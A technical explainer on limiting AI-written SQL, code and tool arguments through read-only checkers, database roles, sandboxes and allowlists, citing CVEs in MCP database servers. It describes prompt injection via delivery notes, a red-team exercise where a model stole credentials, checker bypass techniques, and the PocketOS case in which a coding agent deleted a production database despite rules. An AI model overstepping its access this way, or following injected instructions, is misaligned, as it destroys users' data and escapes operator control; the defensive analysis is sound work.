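# Constraining AI-written code, SQL and tool arguments with read-only queries, validation, sandboxes and dependency limits

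## Why model-written code and queries count as untrusted output

Language models now write database queries, programs and commands that other software executes, often before anyone has read them. Most of this happens inside an agent, a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action. The model produces only text, which becomes an action when it reaches an interpreter. Here, an interpreter is any software that acts on text as instructions, such as a database engine, a shell or Python. Security engineers call such text untrusted when nobody can vouch for its contents before it runs. The usual response is to check the text, limit what it can do, or both.

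Suppose a retailer's database holds 2 million orders and 40,000 customers. An analyst asks the company's agent to find which regions lost repeat customers last quarter and email a chart to the sales director. The agent's program sends the model this request, the table structure (which tables exist and which columns they have) and a list of tools. The model replies with an SQL query, which the program passes to the database engine. The engine builds a parse tree of the query's clauses, function calls and nested statements, then executes the query. The program adds the resulting rows to the text the model reads before its next choice.

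The model then writes Python code to draw the chart. The code needs a package, which may need other packages in turn. All of these are called dependencies, and the model writes a command to install them. Finally, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments, such as `send_report(recipient, file)`. A schema, which is a machine-readable description of the permitted fields, types and values, might require an email address for `recipient` and a file path for `file`. The function may be in the agent's own program or in an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol.

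A database engine runs a model-written query the same way it would run the same query from a human analyst with the same login, because nothing in the query marks it as a model's work.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, includes *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* in its list of ten risks for applications built on language models. The entry covers "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling" of model output before other components receive it. Whoever can influence the prompt can influence the output, so an application that forwards the output unchecked gives that person indirect access to the systems behind it. OWASP separates this from overreliance, which means people trusting a model's answers too much. An analyst who believes a wrong revenue figure is an example of overreliance, whereas an application that runs a model-written query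 that empties the orders table has handled output improperly, even if the analyst was sceptical of the model.

OWASP's leading advice is to treat the model "as any other user" under a zero-trust approach, in which no request gets access merely because it comes from inside the system. The model's output therefore gets the same validation as a stranger's input. OWASP also warns that the damage grows when the application gives the model more privileges than its end users have. The comparison with a user is useful but slightly understates the risk. Most users of a web shop supply a name, an address or a search term, whereas the retailer's agent supplies whole programs, as a temporary contractor at a database console might.

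### Why query parameters cannot be the main defence

The difference is clearest in SQL injection, a weakness that programmers have known how to fix for decades. Suppose the retailer's website lets customers look up their own orders. The programmer writes the statement in advance, `SELECT total FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ?`, with a placeholder for the customer number. The database engine parses this statement before it receives the customer's text, so it treats the text only as a value to compare with the `customer_id` column. Injection becomes possible when the program instead pastes the text into the statement before parsing, because part of the text can then become a new condition or a second statement.

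Query parameters work because the programmer wrote the code, a stranger supplied the data, and the two reach the database engine separately.

The analyst agent's query has no boundary between trusted code and untrusted values. The model wrote the verb, tables, joins and conditions as well as any values, so the whole statement is untrusted. The agent's program can still require the model to put values into placeholders, which is worth doing when a value comes from a customer record. But placeholders only keep values from changing the statement, and the statement itself may be harmful.

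OWASP recommends parameterised queries for every database operation that involves model output, but they can offer little protection on their own. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a chat feature lets users have SQL written for them, a user asks for all tables to be deleted, and the application runs the resulting query without scrutiny. Parameterisation doesn't help here because a statement that drops a table contains no value to put in a placeholder. The recommendation suits a different design, in which a programmer writes the queries and the model only chooses among them and fills in values such as dates and regions. This design keeps code separate from data, although the model can still supply a well-formed but wrong value, such as another customer's number. A retailer that needs a dozen standard reports should probably adopt it. However, it can't answer questions that nobody foresaw, and companies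 usually want an agent to answer those.

The main defence for free-form queries therefore has to be inspecting the parse tree before execution and running the statement under a database role (a database account together with its rights) that can do little harm.

### Mistakes, injected instructions and overreach

A harmful query or program can start as a simple mistake. If the model misreads a column name or leaves out a condition, a query meant for one region can match every order in the table. Models also name packages that do not exist, a mistake called package hallucination that human programmers seldom make. OWASP points out that developers who follow such a suggestion may download malware.

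Attackers can also cause harmful output deliberately through prompt injection, which means placing text in what a model reads so that the model follows their instructions. At the retailer, the text could be in an order's delivery note. The attacker would need only an ordinary customer account, because the agent fetches the note along with the rest of the row. The instructions can also come through the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher got an employee to run a harmless-looking prompt that included instructions to steal credentials. The model carried out the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Filters that look for departures from the user's wishes could not catch this, because the user had submitted the request.

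A model can also overreach, even when nobody attacks it and it understands the task well enough, by taking an action nobody asked for because it seems to bring the task closer to completion. Anthropic groups this with mistakes under "model misbehavior", and observes that more capable models make fewer errors but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions. A better model may therefore write fewer broken queries and still need limits. Anthropic treats deliberate or careless misuse by the user as a separate risk, and OWASP's example of deleted tables fits that category.

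Training and filtering reduce these risks but don't remove them, as Anthropic's figures for its own products show. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. A filter for overeager actions in Anthropic's coding agent catches roughly 83% of them before execution, so about one in six goes ahead. These results are good, though the vendor reported them itself. Even a low success rate leaves a risk when many people can try. A shop with 40,000 customers has 40,000 people who can write a delivery note, some of them more than once. Anthropic concludes that defences in the model aren't enough on their own.

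Limits outside the model are useful because they apply whatever the cause of a bad output. If the model's database role lacks permission to delete, the database rejects a deletion whether the model made a mistake, followed malicious instructions planted in a delivery note, or did more than it was asked.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

The rule behind such a role is least privilege, which gives a program only the rights its task needs. The standard statement comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which says that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reproduced in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They added that the rule leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a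 privilege.

The rule limits the analyst agent to reading the orders table and a few columns of the customer table, writing to one folder, installing packages from a short list, and sending reports to colleagues. It can't prevent the agent from sending the wrong report, because the agent needs permission to send reports to do its job.

Saltzer and Schroeder also argue that the list of rights should be an allowlist, which permits only what is listed, rather than a denylist, which permits everything except what is listed. Their reason is that omissions from an allowlist are safer and get noticed sooner. If the retailer's administrator forgets about the payroll table, an allowlist keeps the agent from reading it, and anyone who needs it complains the same day. With a denylist, the same mistake lets the agent read everyone's salary without anyone noticing.

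A list of rights does nothing until some component applies it. An enforcement point is the component that can refuse an action, whatever the model wrote. The classic requirements for one are older than the personal computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked about computers shared by people with different security clearances. The panel worried less about outsiders than about a malicious user with legitimate access who could write programs, and a wall around the machine does nothing against someone already inside. Its answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

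- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Agent designs can fail each of these requirements. If a safety check runs in the same Python process as the generated code, that code can change the check. If a filter sits in front of the database but the agent also holds a password for a direct connection, some queries can bypass the filter. The size requirement is the hardest to meet. Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which the panel judged far too large to test completely. Modern database engines and operating system kernels are even larger, so the enforcement points agents rely on today meet this requirement only loosely. It is more useful as a reason to prefer the simpler of two mechanisms.

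Instructions to the model are not an enforcement point. The model receives them as text, alongside the delivery notes and web pages that may contradict them, and no component stops the model when it departs from them.

Anderson's panel thought a secure query system was feasible even on the machines of 1972, provided that its users could only run queries and could not use the system for general programming. The retailer's analyst agent breaks that condition as soon as it writes Python. Its code therefore needs a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. The sandbox could be a container, which is a group of processes that has a separate view of files and network but shares the host's kernel, or a microVM, which is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, built to start quickly. The sandbox can also restrict egress, the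 network traffic that leaves it.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The written rules were strict, but the access rights were loose. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is a first-hand account by the company's founder, Crane, from the day after the event. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it ran into credentials that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found the API token it needed, a string that a program presents in place of a password, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains,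 but it also gave the right to delete volumes, and this volume held the production database. The deletion took a single request and nine seconds, with no confirmation step.

Rules against this were in place. Crane quotes one instruction never to guess and another never to run destructive git commands unless the user asks. When he questioned the agent afterwards, it listed the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain itself writes a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the cause. It does suggest that the rules were in the text the model had in front of it. The git rule, read literally, does not cover a web request to a hosting provider. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", where a system prompt is the set of standing instructions an operator gives a model.

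Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that the request was authenticated, so the company's API carried it out as it would have carried out one from a deployment script. Railway's dashboard delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the older API that the agent called had no delay. Crane had complained that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab disputes this, saying that Railway also offers narrower tokens tied to a workspace, a project or an environment, though he concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. A token tied to the staging environment could not have reached production, and both men agree that this one had far more access than its job required.

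Reports differ on how much data PocketOS lost. In his first post, Crane wrote that the backups had disappeared with the volume and that he had restored a three-month-old copy. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. On 1 May, after the restoration, Techzine still reported that data from recent months "could not be fully recovered", which matches the earlier situation. The data therefore very probably came back, although the claim that all of it did rests on Railway's word. Crane had meanwhile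 spent a day helping rental firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers waited at the counter.

Railway then moved the protection into its own platform, where an agent could not bypass it. Deletions through the programming interface can now be undone for 48 hours, just like those from the dashboard, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

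### Four questions for any limit

A limit on model output can sound stronger than it is, and four questions help to find out how strong it really is.

1. What does it check? A schema can establish that a recipient is an email address without establishing that this person should get the report.
2. Where does enforcement happen? A refusal by the database engine binds the agent in a way that a sentence in the prompt does not.
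3. What happens when the check itself fails? If a query checker crashes on a statement it can't parse, the program around it must either block the statement or run it, and somebody should have decided which.
4. Which harmful outputs still pass? There are always some, including harmful uses of rights the agent needs.

Railway delays every volume deletion by 48 hours, whatever the reason for it. Railway enforces the delay in its own interface, which the agent can call but not alter. The delay has already failed once. It was in place in April, but an old route bypassed it and allowed immediate deletion. Even when it works, the delay doesn't stop a deletion that nobody notices for two days, a command that empties the tables but leaves the volume in place, or a query that copies the customer list.

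## Checking whether an SQL statement only reads

The retailer's analyst agent needs to read the orders and customer tables but never to change them. A natural limit is a checker, which is code between the model and the database engine that refuses any statement that does more than read. Many MCP servers for databases contain one, often behind a tool or setting with "read-only" in its name. In 2025 and 2026, researchers bypassed a good number of these checkers. Some had bugs, while others worked as their programmers intended but used a weaker definition of "read-only" than their users did.

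People use the term for three different properties:

- *SELECT-first*: the text begins with the word `SELECT`.
- *Table-preserving*: executing the text changes no table, neither its rows nor its structure.
- *Effect-free*: executing the text changes nothing that another session, a later query or the server's operating system could notice, apart from the load of running it.

An effect-free statement is always table-preserving, but a table-preserving statement can have other effects. `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE` locks the rows it returns, so other sessions can't change them until the transaction ends. It changes no orders, but it can delay checkout in a busy shop. A statement that begins with `SELECT` isn't guaranteed to have either property, and some statements that begin with another word, such as MySQL's `SHOW TABLES`, have both.

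### The argument for a simple check

A simple checker accepts any text that starts with `SELECT` as safe to run, on the assumption that a `SELECT` does not write. PAIML's *SQL Safety and Injection Prevention*, a course chapter on MCP servers, teaches this test and adds a search for dangerous keywords.

A statement can pass a check that it is a `SELECT` and still change the database. In PostgreSQL, a `SELECT` can call any function that the database role may execute, and that function can contain a `DELETE`. `SELECT ... INTO` creates a new table.

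The argument also has two gaps. A text can contain several statements, of which only the first begins with `SELECT`. And a statement that doesn't write to a table can still be unsafe, because some built-in functions end other users' sessions or return files from the server's disk. AI2SQL's *Your "Read-Only" Database MCP Probably Isn't* makes a similar point that a check for write statements can classify a statement correctly but miss dangerous functions that the statement calls.

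### Four checks, from weakest to strongest

A prefix check strips leading spaces, converts the text to lower case and compares its first six letters with `select`. This takes one line of code and no knowledge of SQL.

A keyword denylist searches the whole text for words such as `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE`, `DROP`, `ALTER` and `CREATE`, and rejects the text if it finds one. Programmers usually combine it with a prefix check.

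A type check uses a parser to build the statement's parse tree and accepts the statement only if the top level is a `SELECT`. It doesn't mistake words inside column names or text values for commands, because the parser has already identified each word's role.

A tree allowlist uses the same parse tree but checks all of it. For `SELECT region, count(*) FROM orders GROUP BY region`, the tree contains a select statement, a reference to the `orders` table, references to the `region` column and a call to the function `count`. The checker has lists of permitted node types and permitted functions. It accepts SQL text only if the text contains exactly one statement and every node type and every function called in the tree is permitted.

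The table below shows the results of these checks on PostgreSQL statements. A result is wrong if the check accepts a statement that is not effect-free or refuses one that is. The denylist contains the six words above and matches them anywhere, even inside longer words. The type check requires every statement in the text to be a `SELECT`.

| Text | Prefix check | Prefix check and keyword denylist | Type check | Tree allowlist |
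|---|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT total FROM orders` | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| A `SELECT`, then a second statement that writes | wrongly accepts | refuses if the second verb is listed, otherwise wrongly accepts | refuses | refuses |
| A `WITH` clause containing a `DELETE`, then a `SELECT` | refuses | refuses | wrongly accepts | refuses |
| A `SELECT` calling a function with side effects | wrongly accepts | wrongly accepts | wrongly accepts | refuses |
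| `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE` | wrongly accepts | refuses | wrongly accepts | refuses |
| `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` of an `UPDATE` | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| `SELECT last_update FROM orders` | accepts | wrongly refuses | accepts | accepts |
| A `WITH` clause containing only a `SELECT`, then a `SELECT` | wrongly refuses | wrongly refuses | accepts | accepts |
| A `SELECT` calling a harmless function that nobody listed | accepts | accepts | accepts | wrongly refuses |

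The prefix check gets some of its correct refusals by luck. A `WITH` clause names an intermediate result for the rest of the query to use, and PostgreSQL allows that result to come from a `DELETE`, so one query can remove rows and report on them. The node at the top of the tree is still a `SELECT`, so the type check accepts the query. The prefix check refuses it only because that check refuses everything that begins with `WITH`, including many harmless queries that analysts write for questions with several steps, probably including the retailer's question about repeat customers. Once a programmer adds `WITH` to the permitted first words to allow those harmless queries, the prefix check accepts the deletion too.

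`EXPLAIN` is similar. By itself, it shows how the engine would execute a statement without executing it. With `ANALYZE`, the engine executes the statement and reports the actual times, so an `UPDATE` inside it takes effect. The simpler checks reject `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` because it is not a `SELECT`. But an agent can use query plans to repair slow queries, so a programmer has a good reason to permit `EXPLAIN`, and a prefix or type check that permits it without inspecting the rest of the statement will accept the update.

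The denylist rejects `FOR UPDATE` only because the clause contains a listed word. It allows `FOR SHARE`, which also locks rows but contains no listed word.

### Harmless queries that a checker refuses

Denylists that match parts of words cause the most trouble here. The retailer's tables may well have columns called `last_update`, `created_at` and `is_deleted`, which all contain forbidden words. Adding more words to the list makes this worse. Any serious denylist should include `SET`, which changes database settings, but `SET` is also part of `OFFSET`, which many ordinary queries use to skip rows.

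Matching only whole words fixes these cases but still blocks some harmless queries, such as a search for delivery notes that contain the word "delete". Rejecting every query that contains a semicolon is a quick way to stop a second statement, but it also blocks a search for the note "leave with neighbour; ring twice". Only a parser can reliably distinguish a semicolon between statements from one inside a piece of text.

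A tree allowlist will instead reject some legitimate queries, because PostgreSQL has thousands of built-in functions and whoever writes the list will forget some useful ones. People notice these omissions quickly, as with Saltzer and Schroeder's lists of permissions.

An agent can also often recover from a refusal by itself. *AGENTNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a JPMorganChase system that turns questions into SQL, returns any error message to the model and lets it try again, up to four attempts in all. A checker's refusal could go through the same loop. If the message names the refused function, the model can usually rewrite the query with another one, so a gap in the function list probably uses up one attempt. But the model can't write a query about the last update without naming `last_update`, so a denylist that rejects that name may leave the analyst without an answer.

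The same system parses each query with SQLGlot, a library that handles many SQL dialects, to catch syntax errors. This improves the answers but doesn't restrict what a query does, because a well-formed `DELETE` passes the check.

### How prefix checks and denylists have failed

Several vulnerabilities in read-only checkers now have CVE numbers, which public catalogues use to identify known software vulnerabilities. The clearest example is CVE-2025-59333, in a database server for MCP that ExecuteAutomation distributes. *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, reports that the server's `read_query` tool trimmed the text, converted it to lower case and tested whether it began with `select`. This was the only check on the model's text before it reached the database.

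The entry describes two faults. The driver, the library that passes statements to PostgreSQL, accepted several statements in one string. A single `SELECT` could also call functions with side effects, including one that ends other users' sessions. The entry's reproduction demonstrates only the second fault, by stopping another user's long-running query. The severity score of 8.1 out of 10 includes a loss of confidentiality and availability but no unauthorised change to data. This seems to understate the problem, because the entry lists stored functions that update data among those a `SELECT` can call.

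Other programmers made the same assumptions. Node.js Security describes a server from the database company Xata whose code assumed that the driver would execute only one statement per call. The driver had no such limit, and Xata's maintainers removed the server from their repository. Akamai found that an MCP server for Apache Pinot, an analytics database, checked only whether the text began with `SELECT`, so anyone who could reach the server could query any table.

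A denylist on top of the prefix check failed in ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and MySQL databases. The discoverer, Sawicki, in *CVE-2026-48774*, explains how its `run_sql_readonly` tool worked:

1. It converted the whole text to upper case.
2. It refused the text if it contained any of a fixed list of dangerous strings.
3. It accepted the text if it began with a permitted word such as `SELECT`.
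4. It sent the original text to MySQL over a connection that allowed several statements at once.

Sawicki submitted a `SELECT` followed by a command to rename a table. Renaming was not on the checker's list of blocked commands, so the checker accepted the text and MySQL executed both statements. The list also lacked commands that change settings, lock tables or end sessions.

The tool returned only the result of the `SELECT`. An agent, or a person reading its log, would have seen an ordinary successful query, and Sawicki had to look in the database to see that the table had been renamed. The only visible symptom was that the next query on the same connection failed, because ProxySQL had left the second statement's result unread. He reproduced the fault in versions 4.0.6 to 4.0.8, and version 4.0.9 fixes it. An attacker could exploit it only if ProxySQL's MCP feature was switched on and reachable,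 and could do only what ProxySQL's database account allowed.

The PostgreSQL server from Amazon's AWS Labs projects had a similar gap. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) attributes it to "an incomplete list of disallowed inputs" that could let someone modify data despite the read-only limit. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* says the list omitted a function that changes database settings from within a query. The attacker plants SQL in content that a legitimate user's agent handles, like the retailer's delivery notes, and never connects to the database. A second AWS bulletin (2026), published five days later, reports that a more serious weakness in the same checker could let an attacker run commands on the machine that hosts the database. Version 1.1.7 of the server fixes both.

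The widest survey of such failures is by the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand. He published a series on SQL MCP servers in July 2026, and Hildebrand (2026), in *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, a recorded talk, returned to the subject in September. Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, reports that the July series found bypasses in 14 servers, including MariaDB's official one, and sorts them into three patterns:

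- Denylists missed a command. One omission was `SET`, which can change a user's password in some databases.
- Checkers accepted several statements in one text, or a `WITH` clause that concealed a write.
- Servers pasted tool arguments into their own SQL.

The last pattern is ordinary SQL injection, and the fix is to use query parameters in the server's own statements rather than to improve the checker for the agent's queries.

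The figure of 14 needs some care because it comes second-hand from the founder of a company that sells a competing product. His article also dates the work on Anthropic's reference PostgreSQL server to April 2026, though Datadog Security Labs published it in August 2025. He doesn't say how many servers Hildebrand tested, so the figure supports the claim that these mistakes recur across products, but it can't be used to estimate what share of servers have them. The official records for ExecuteAutomation, ProxySQL and AWS Labs are stronger evidence, and they show two of the same patterns.

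### When the checker and the database read different things

HOL also reports that, before the repair, the AWS Labs checker normalised the text before testing it, which removed a comment marker at the end. The repaired version tests the raw text. A checker that tests a normalised copy can misjudge the text that the database receives, even if it judges the copy correctly.

The same thing can happen when both programs receive identical text, because SQL has many dialects. The expression `5--2` is a harmless example. MySQL treats two dashes as the start of a comment only if a space or similar character follows them, so it subtracts minus two from five and returns 7. PostgreSQL treats everything after the dashes as a comment and returns 5. PostgreSQL also treats `"region"` as a column name, whereas MySQL treats it as text unless an administrator changes a setting.

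These differences matter for safety when they change where a comment or a text value ends, because a checker may then skip words as part of a comment while the database executes them. MySQL also executes the contents of one special form of comment, so that a script can include instructions for MySQL that other databases ignore. A checker with a general SQL parser may discard those instructions before it inspects the statement.

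HeimdaLLM is a tool that checks SQL statements by their parse trees. Its documentation, *Safely executing LLM-generated SQL*, names grammar and parsing as the method's main risks, because every database has its quirks. It proposes adding each newly found error to a suite of automated tests. These tests prevent old errors from returning, but they can't find a quirk that nobody has thought of.

The more thorough fix is to use the database's own parser. PostgreSQL's parser is available as a separate library, and *SqlAugur*, an MCP server for Microsoft's SQL Server, uses Microsoft's official parser for that dialect. The parser's version and settings should also match the database's, since new releases add syntax and some settings change what a quotation mark means. A checker that uses the same parser as the database should find the same end to every comment, but it can still classify a harmful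 statement as harmless.

### Checking every node

A checker with a tree allowlist can work through these steps:

1. Parse the text with the database's own parser. If parsing fails, refuse the text.
2. Count the statements, and refuse the text unless there is exactly one.
3. Visit every node in the tree, and refuse the text if a node's kind is not on the list.
4. Find the name of the function at every call, wherever the call occurs, and refuse the text if the name is not on the list.
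5. Send the database exactly the text that went through the parser.

Each step rejects any query it cannot confirm is safe. If a new PostgreSQL release adds a type of clause, the checker rejects queries that contain it until someone has checked what the clause does. Accepting unknown nodes would turn the tree allowlist back into a denylist.

The connection can also enforce the limit of one statement, so that a mistake in the checker's counting does less harm. Sawicki recommends switching off multiple statements on the MySQL connection. PostgreSQL's extended query protocol, one of two ways a program can submit SQL, accepts only one statement per request.

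A checker that uses the database's own parser can still miss function calls, as CVE-2026-85620 shows. In its restricted mode, the server Postgres MCP Pro used PostgreSQL's parser and compared function names with an allowlist. The parser represents an ordinary function call as a `FuncCall` node, but it wraps a call in the `FROM` clause, where a query normally names its tables, in a `RangeFunction` node. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* explains that the server did not apply its function check to calls in the `FROM` clause. Functions that the server refused elsewhere in a query, including ones that read files on the database server, could therefore run there.

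VulnCheck rates the flaw at 9.2 out of 10, and OSV's record of the same name (2026) lists all versions up to 0.3.0 as affected. A fix was under review but had not been released when Callahan (2026) wrote *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security* in early September.

Refusing unknown nodes would not have prevented this, because the server permitted `RangeFunction` nodes and did not check the function inside them. The fix is to check the function name of every call in one routine, whatever node surrounds the call, and to test that routine with a forbidden function in every position where the grammar allows one.

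The flaw also shows a limit of read-only checks. A query that returns a file from the server's disk begins with `SELECT`, changes no table and has no side effect, so it is read-only, but the file it returns may contain passwords. The function list has to exclude functions that read from places the agent should not access, as well as functions that change things.

Even a faultless tree allowlist can miss a write, because a parse tree contains a function's name but not its code. Suppose the retailer's programmers have written `order_summary()`, which returns totals and also marks the order as viewed. If someone puts it on the list because of its name, the checker will accept a write every time the agent calls it. Views, which are stored queries that other queries can use like tables, cause the same problem, because the tree for a query on a view doesn't show which functions the view calls.

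Some functions also run with their creator's rights, which can exceed the agent's. Navigator's *MCP database servers’ “read-only mode” is a string check*, an anonymous review of three MCP servers' source code, found that only one used a proper parser and that such functions could bypass even that one. The list should therefore contain only functions whose code somebody has read, along with the code of any functions they call.

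Sources disagree about how far to rely on such a checker. HeimdaLLM claims that analysing the parse tree can in theory stop every unsafe query, and rates read-only database accounts poorly because they can still read restricted data. Callahan and Vivek argue that a flaw in any checker leaves the database exposed unless the account itself lacks write permission. HeimdaLLM's claim is too strong, because the parse tree often doesn't show what a function does. But its complaint about accounts is fair, and a checker can enforce rules that are laborious to express as permissions, such as a short list of allowed functions. The two sides are mostly worried about different harms, so a retailer that wants to avoid both lost orders and leaked customer records has reason to use both a checker and a read-only account.

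The PostgreSQL connector in Redpanda's data platform refuses certain locking functions by name, but the platform's manual warns that a connection can still reach one indirectly and calls the refusal "a safeguard rather than a guarantee". The manual tells administrators to also connect with a database user that has only read privileges, because those permissions apply however the statement reaches the database.

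## Making the database refuse writes

Redpanda advises connecting with a read-only user, which lets the database engine, rather than a separate checker, decide whether to allow a write. A checker has to predict what a statement will do from its text. The engine applies its permission rules when the statement is about to use a table, even if the table's name appears only inside a function that the statement calls.

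PostgreSQL offers four ways to refuse writes:

- A *SELECT-only role* has the right to read certain tables and no right to change any.
- A *read-only transaction* is a group of statements during which the engine refuses most writes, even if the role may write at other times.
- A *read-only connection* starts every transaction in that mode unless a statement asks for the other one.
- A *read replica* is a second server that copies the changes made on the main server and accepts no others.

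Restricted permissions and read-only transactions differ mainly in who can turn them off. Only an administrator or a table's owner can grant write access, but SQL written by the model can end a read-only transaction.

### A role for the analyst agent

The retailer's agent needs the orders table and a few columns of the customer table. An administrator can set that up as follows, adding a password separately:

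```sql
CREATE ROLE analyst_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO analyst_agent;
GRANT SELECT (customer_id, region, created_at)
  ON customers TO analyst_agent;
```

Suppose the model writes a query whose `WITH` clause deletes orders, which a check of the statement's type would accept. PostgreSQL plans the query, checks the role's rights on every table in the plan, finds no `DELETE` right on `orders` and returns an error before it changes a row. A `DELETE` that follows another statement in the same text fails the same way. So does `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE`, because row locks require the `UPDATE` right. `SELECT * FROM customers` also fails, because the star includes the email addresses, which the grant leaves out. The payroll table needs no rule, because a new table is closed to everyone except its owner and the administrators.

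An `UPDATE` whose condition is never true is a good test of the role. PostgreSQL checks rights before it looks for matching rows, so the statement should fail with a permission error. If it reports zero changed rows, the role can write. The test has to use the agent's login, because an administrator's session has different rights.

### Rights that nobody meant to grant

Besides the rights described in the three statements above, the role has those of `PUBLIC`, a built-in group that contains all roles. According to PostgreSQL's manual, `PUBLIC` gets no rights on new tables, but its members may connect to new databases, create temporary tables in them and execute new functions. Revoking one of these rights from `analyst_agent` alone changes nothing, because the role still has it through the group. The administrator has to revoke it from `PUBLIC` and then grant it to the roles that need it.

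The danger of an executable function depends on whose rights it runs with. In PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION*, `SECURITY INVOKER`, the default, runs the function with its caller's rights, and `SECURITY DEFINER` runs it with its owner's. The agent has no right to update anything, so when it calls the retailer's `order_summary()`, the `UPDATE` inside fails under `SECURITY INVOKER` but succeeds under `SECURITY DEFINER`.

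By default, PostgreSQL lets every user execute owner-rights functions. In the thread *Why security-definer functions are executable by public by default?*, archived by Postgres Pro, Tom Lane, one of the main developers, explained that such a function exists to give people access to something they can't reach themselves, so it would be useless if it started without privileges. This default is reasonable when the callers are staff running known programs, but it also lets an agent call each new owner-rights function until somebody revokes that permission.

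CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* recommends revoking `EXECUTE` on these functions from `PUBLIC`, granting it only to users who need it, and fixing each function's search path. The search path is the list of namespaces PostgreSQL searches when a table or function is named without its namespace. If callers can create objects in a namespace on that list, the function may use their object with the owner's rights instead of the intended one. The namespace for temporary objects should therefore come last, and untrusted users shouldn't be able to create objects in any of the others. Before version 15, PostgreSQL let every role create objects in the standard namespace, and a database upgraded from an older version can still have that setting. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* says the strongest protection is tight control over who can define objects.

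A table's owner can change or drop it regardless of the grants above. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of the manual's chapter, explains that no `REVOKE` removes this right. Members of the owning role can inherit it. Small companies often run their website through the account that created the tables, and if the agent uses that account too, the grants have no effect. The tables should belong to a separate role that only deployment scripts use.

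The agent also has to log in as the restricted role. Some programs log in with a powerful account and switch to a weaker role before each query, but SQL written by the model can switch the session back with a single statement.

### Read-only transactions and connections

PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* lists the commands that PostgreSQL refuses in a read-only transaction:

- `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE`, `MERGE` and `COPY FROM`, unless they write to a temporary table
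- all `CREATE`, `ALTER` and `DROP` commands
- `COMMENT`, `GRANT`, `REVOKE` and `TRUNCATE`
- `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` and `EXECUTE`, if they would run one of the commands above

The PostgreSQL manual describes read-only mode as a "high-level notion of read-only that does not prevent all writes to disk". For example, the mode blocks `COPY FROM`, which loads a file into a table, but not `COPY TO`, so an account with permission to write files on the server can still export a table there. It also allows functions that end other sessions or return the contents of files.

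A read-only transaction does cover statements inside functions, whoever's rights the function uses. `order_summary()` therefore can't mark an order as viewed during one, even with its owner's rights. A `SELECT`-only role alone would allow that change, so the two mechanisms work well together. A function could still avoid the read-only restriction by opening its own connection to the database, which is another reason to read its code before letting the agent call it.

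The read-only mode lasts only as long as the transaction, and SQL text can end the transaction with `COMMIT` or `ROLLBACK`. PostgreSQL also lets a statement switch a transaction from read-only to read-write until the first query has run in it, as the developer Peter Eisentraut wrote in *SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE affects SET TRANSACTION READ ONLY* on the pgsql-docs mailing list (2016).

A read-only connection is slightly safer than a read-only transaction. The administrator or the driver makes read-only the session's default, so a transaction that begins after an unexpected `COMMIT` is also read-only. But any transaction can override the default, and the session can change it. Administrators can also set this default on a role and call it read-only, but that protects much less than a role without write grants.

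### The reference Postgres MCP server

Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL enforced its read-only promise with a transaction alone. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), published on 21 August, describes how that failed. For every query, the server's code did the following:

1. It took a connection from a pool, a set of open connections that successive calls share.
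2. It sent `BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY`.
3. It sent the model's text and collected the rows.
4. It sent `ROLLBACK` and put the connection back in the pool.

PostgreSQL refused the text if it was a single command to drop tables. But the driver's query function accepted several statements in one string, so a text could end the read-only transaction with its first statement and write with its second. The server's `ROLLBACK` then had nothing to undo and produced only a warning that no transaction was in progress. Datadog's demonstration deleted every table in the database this way.

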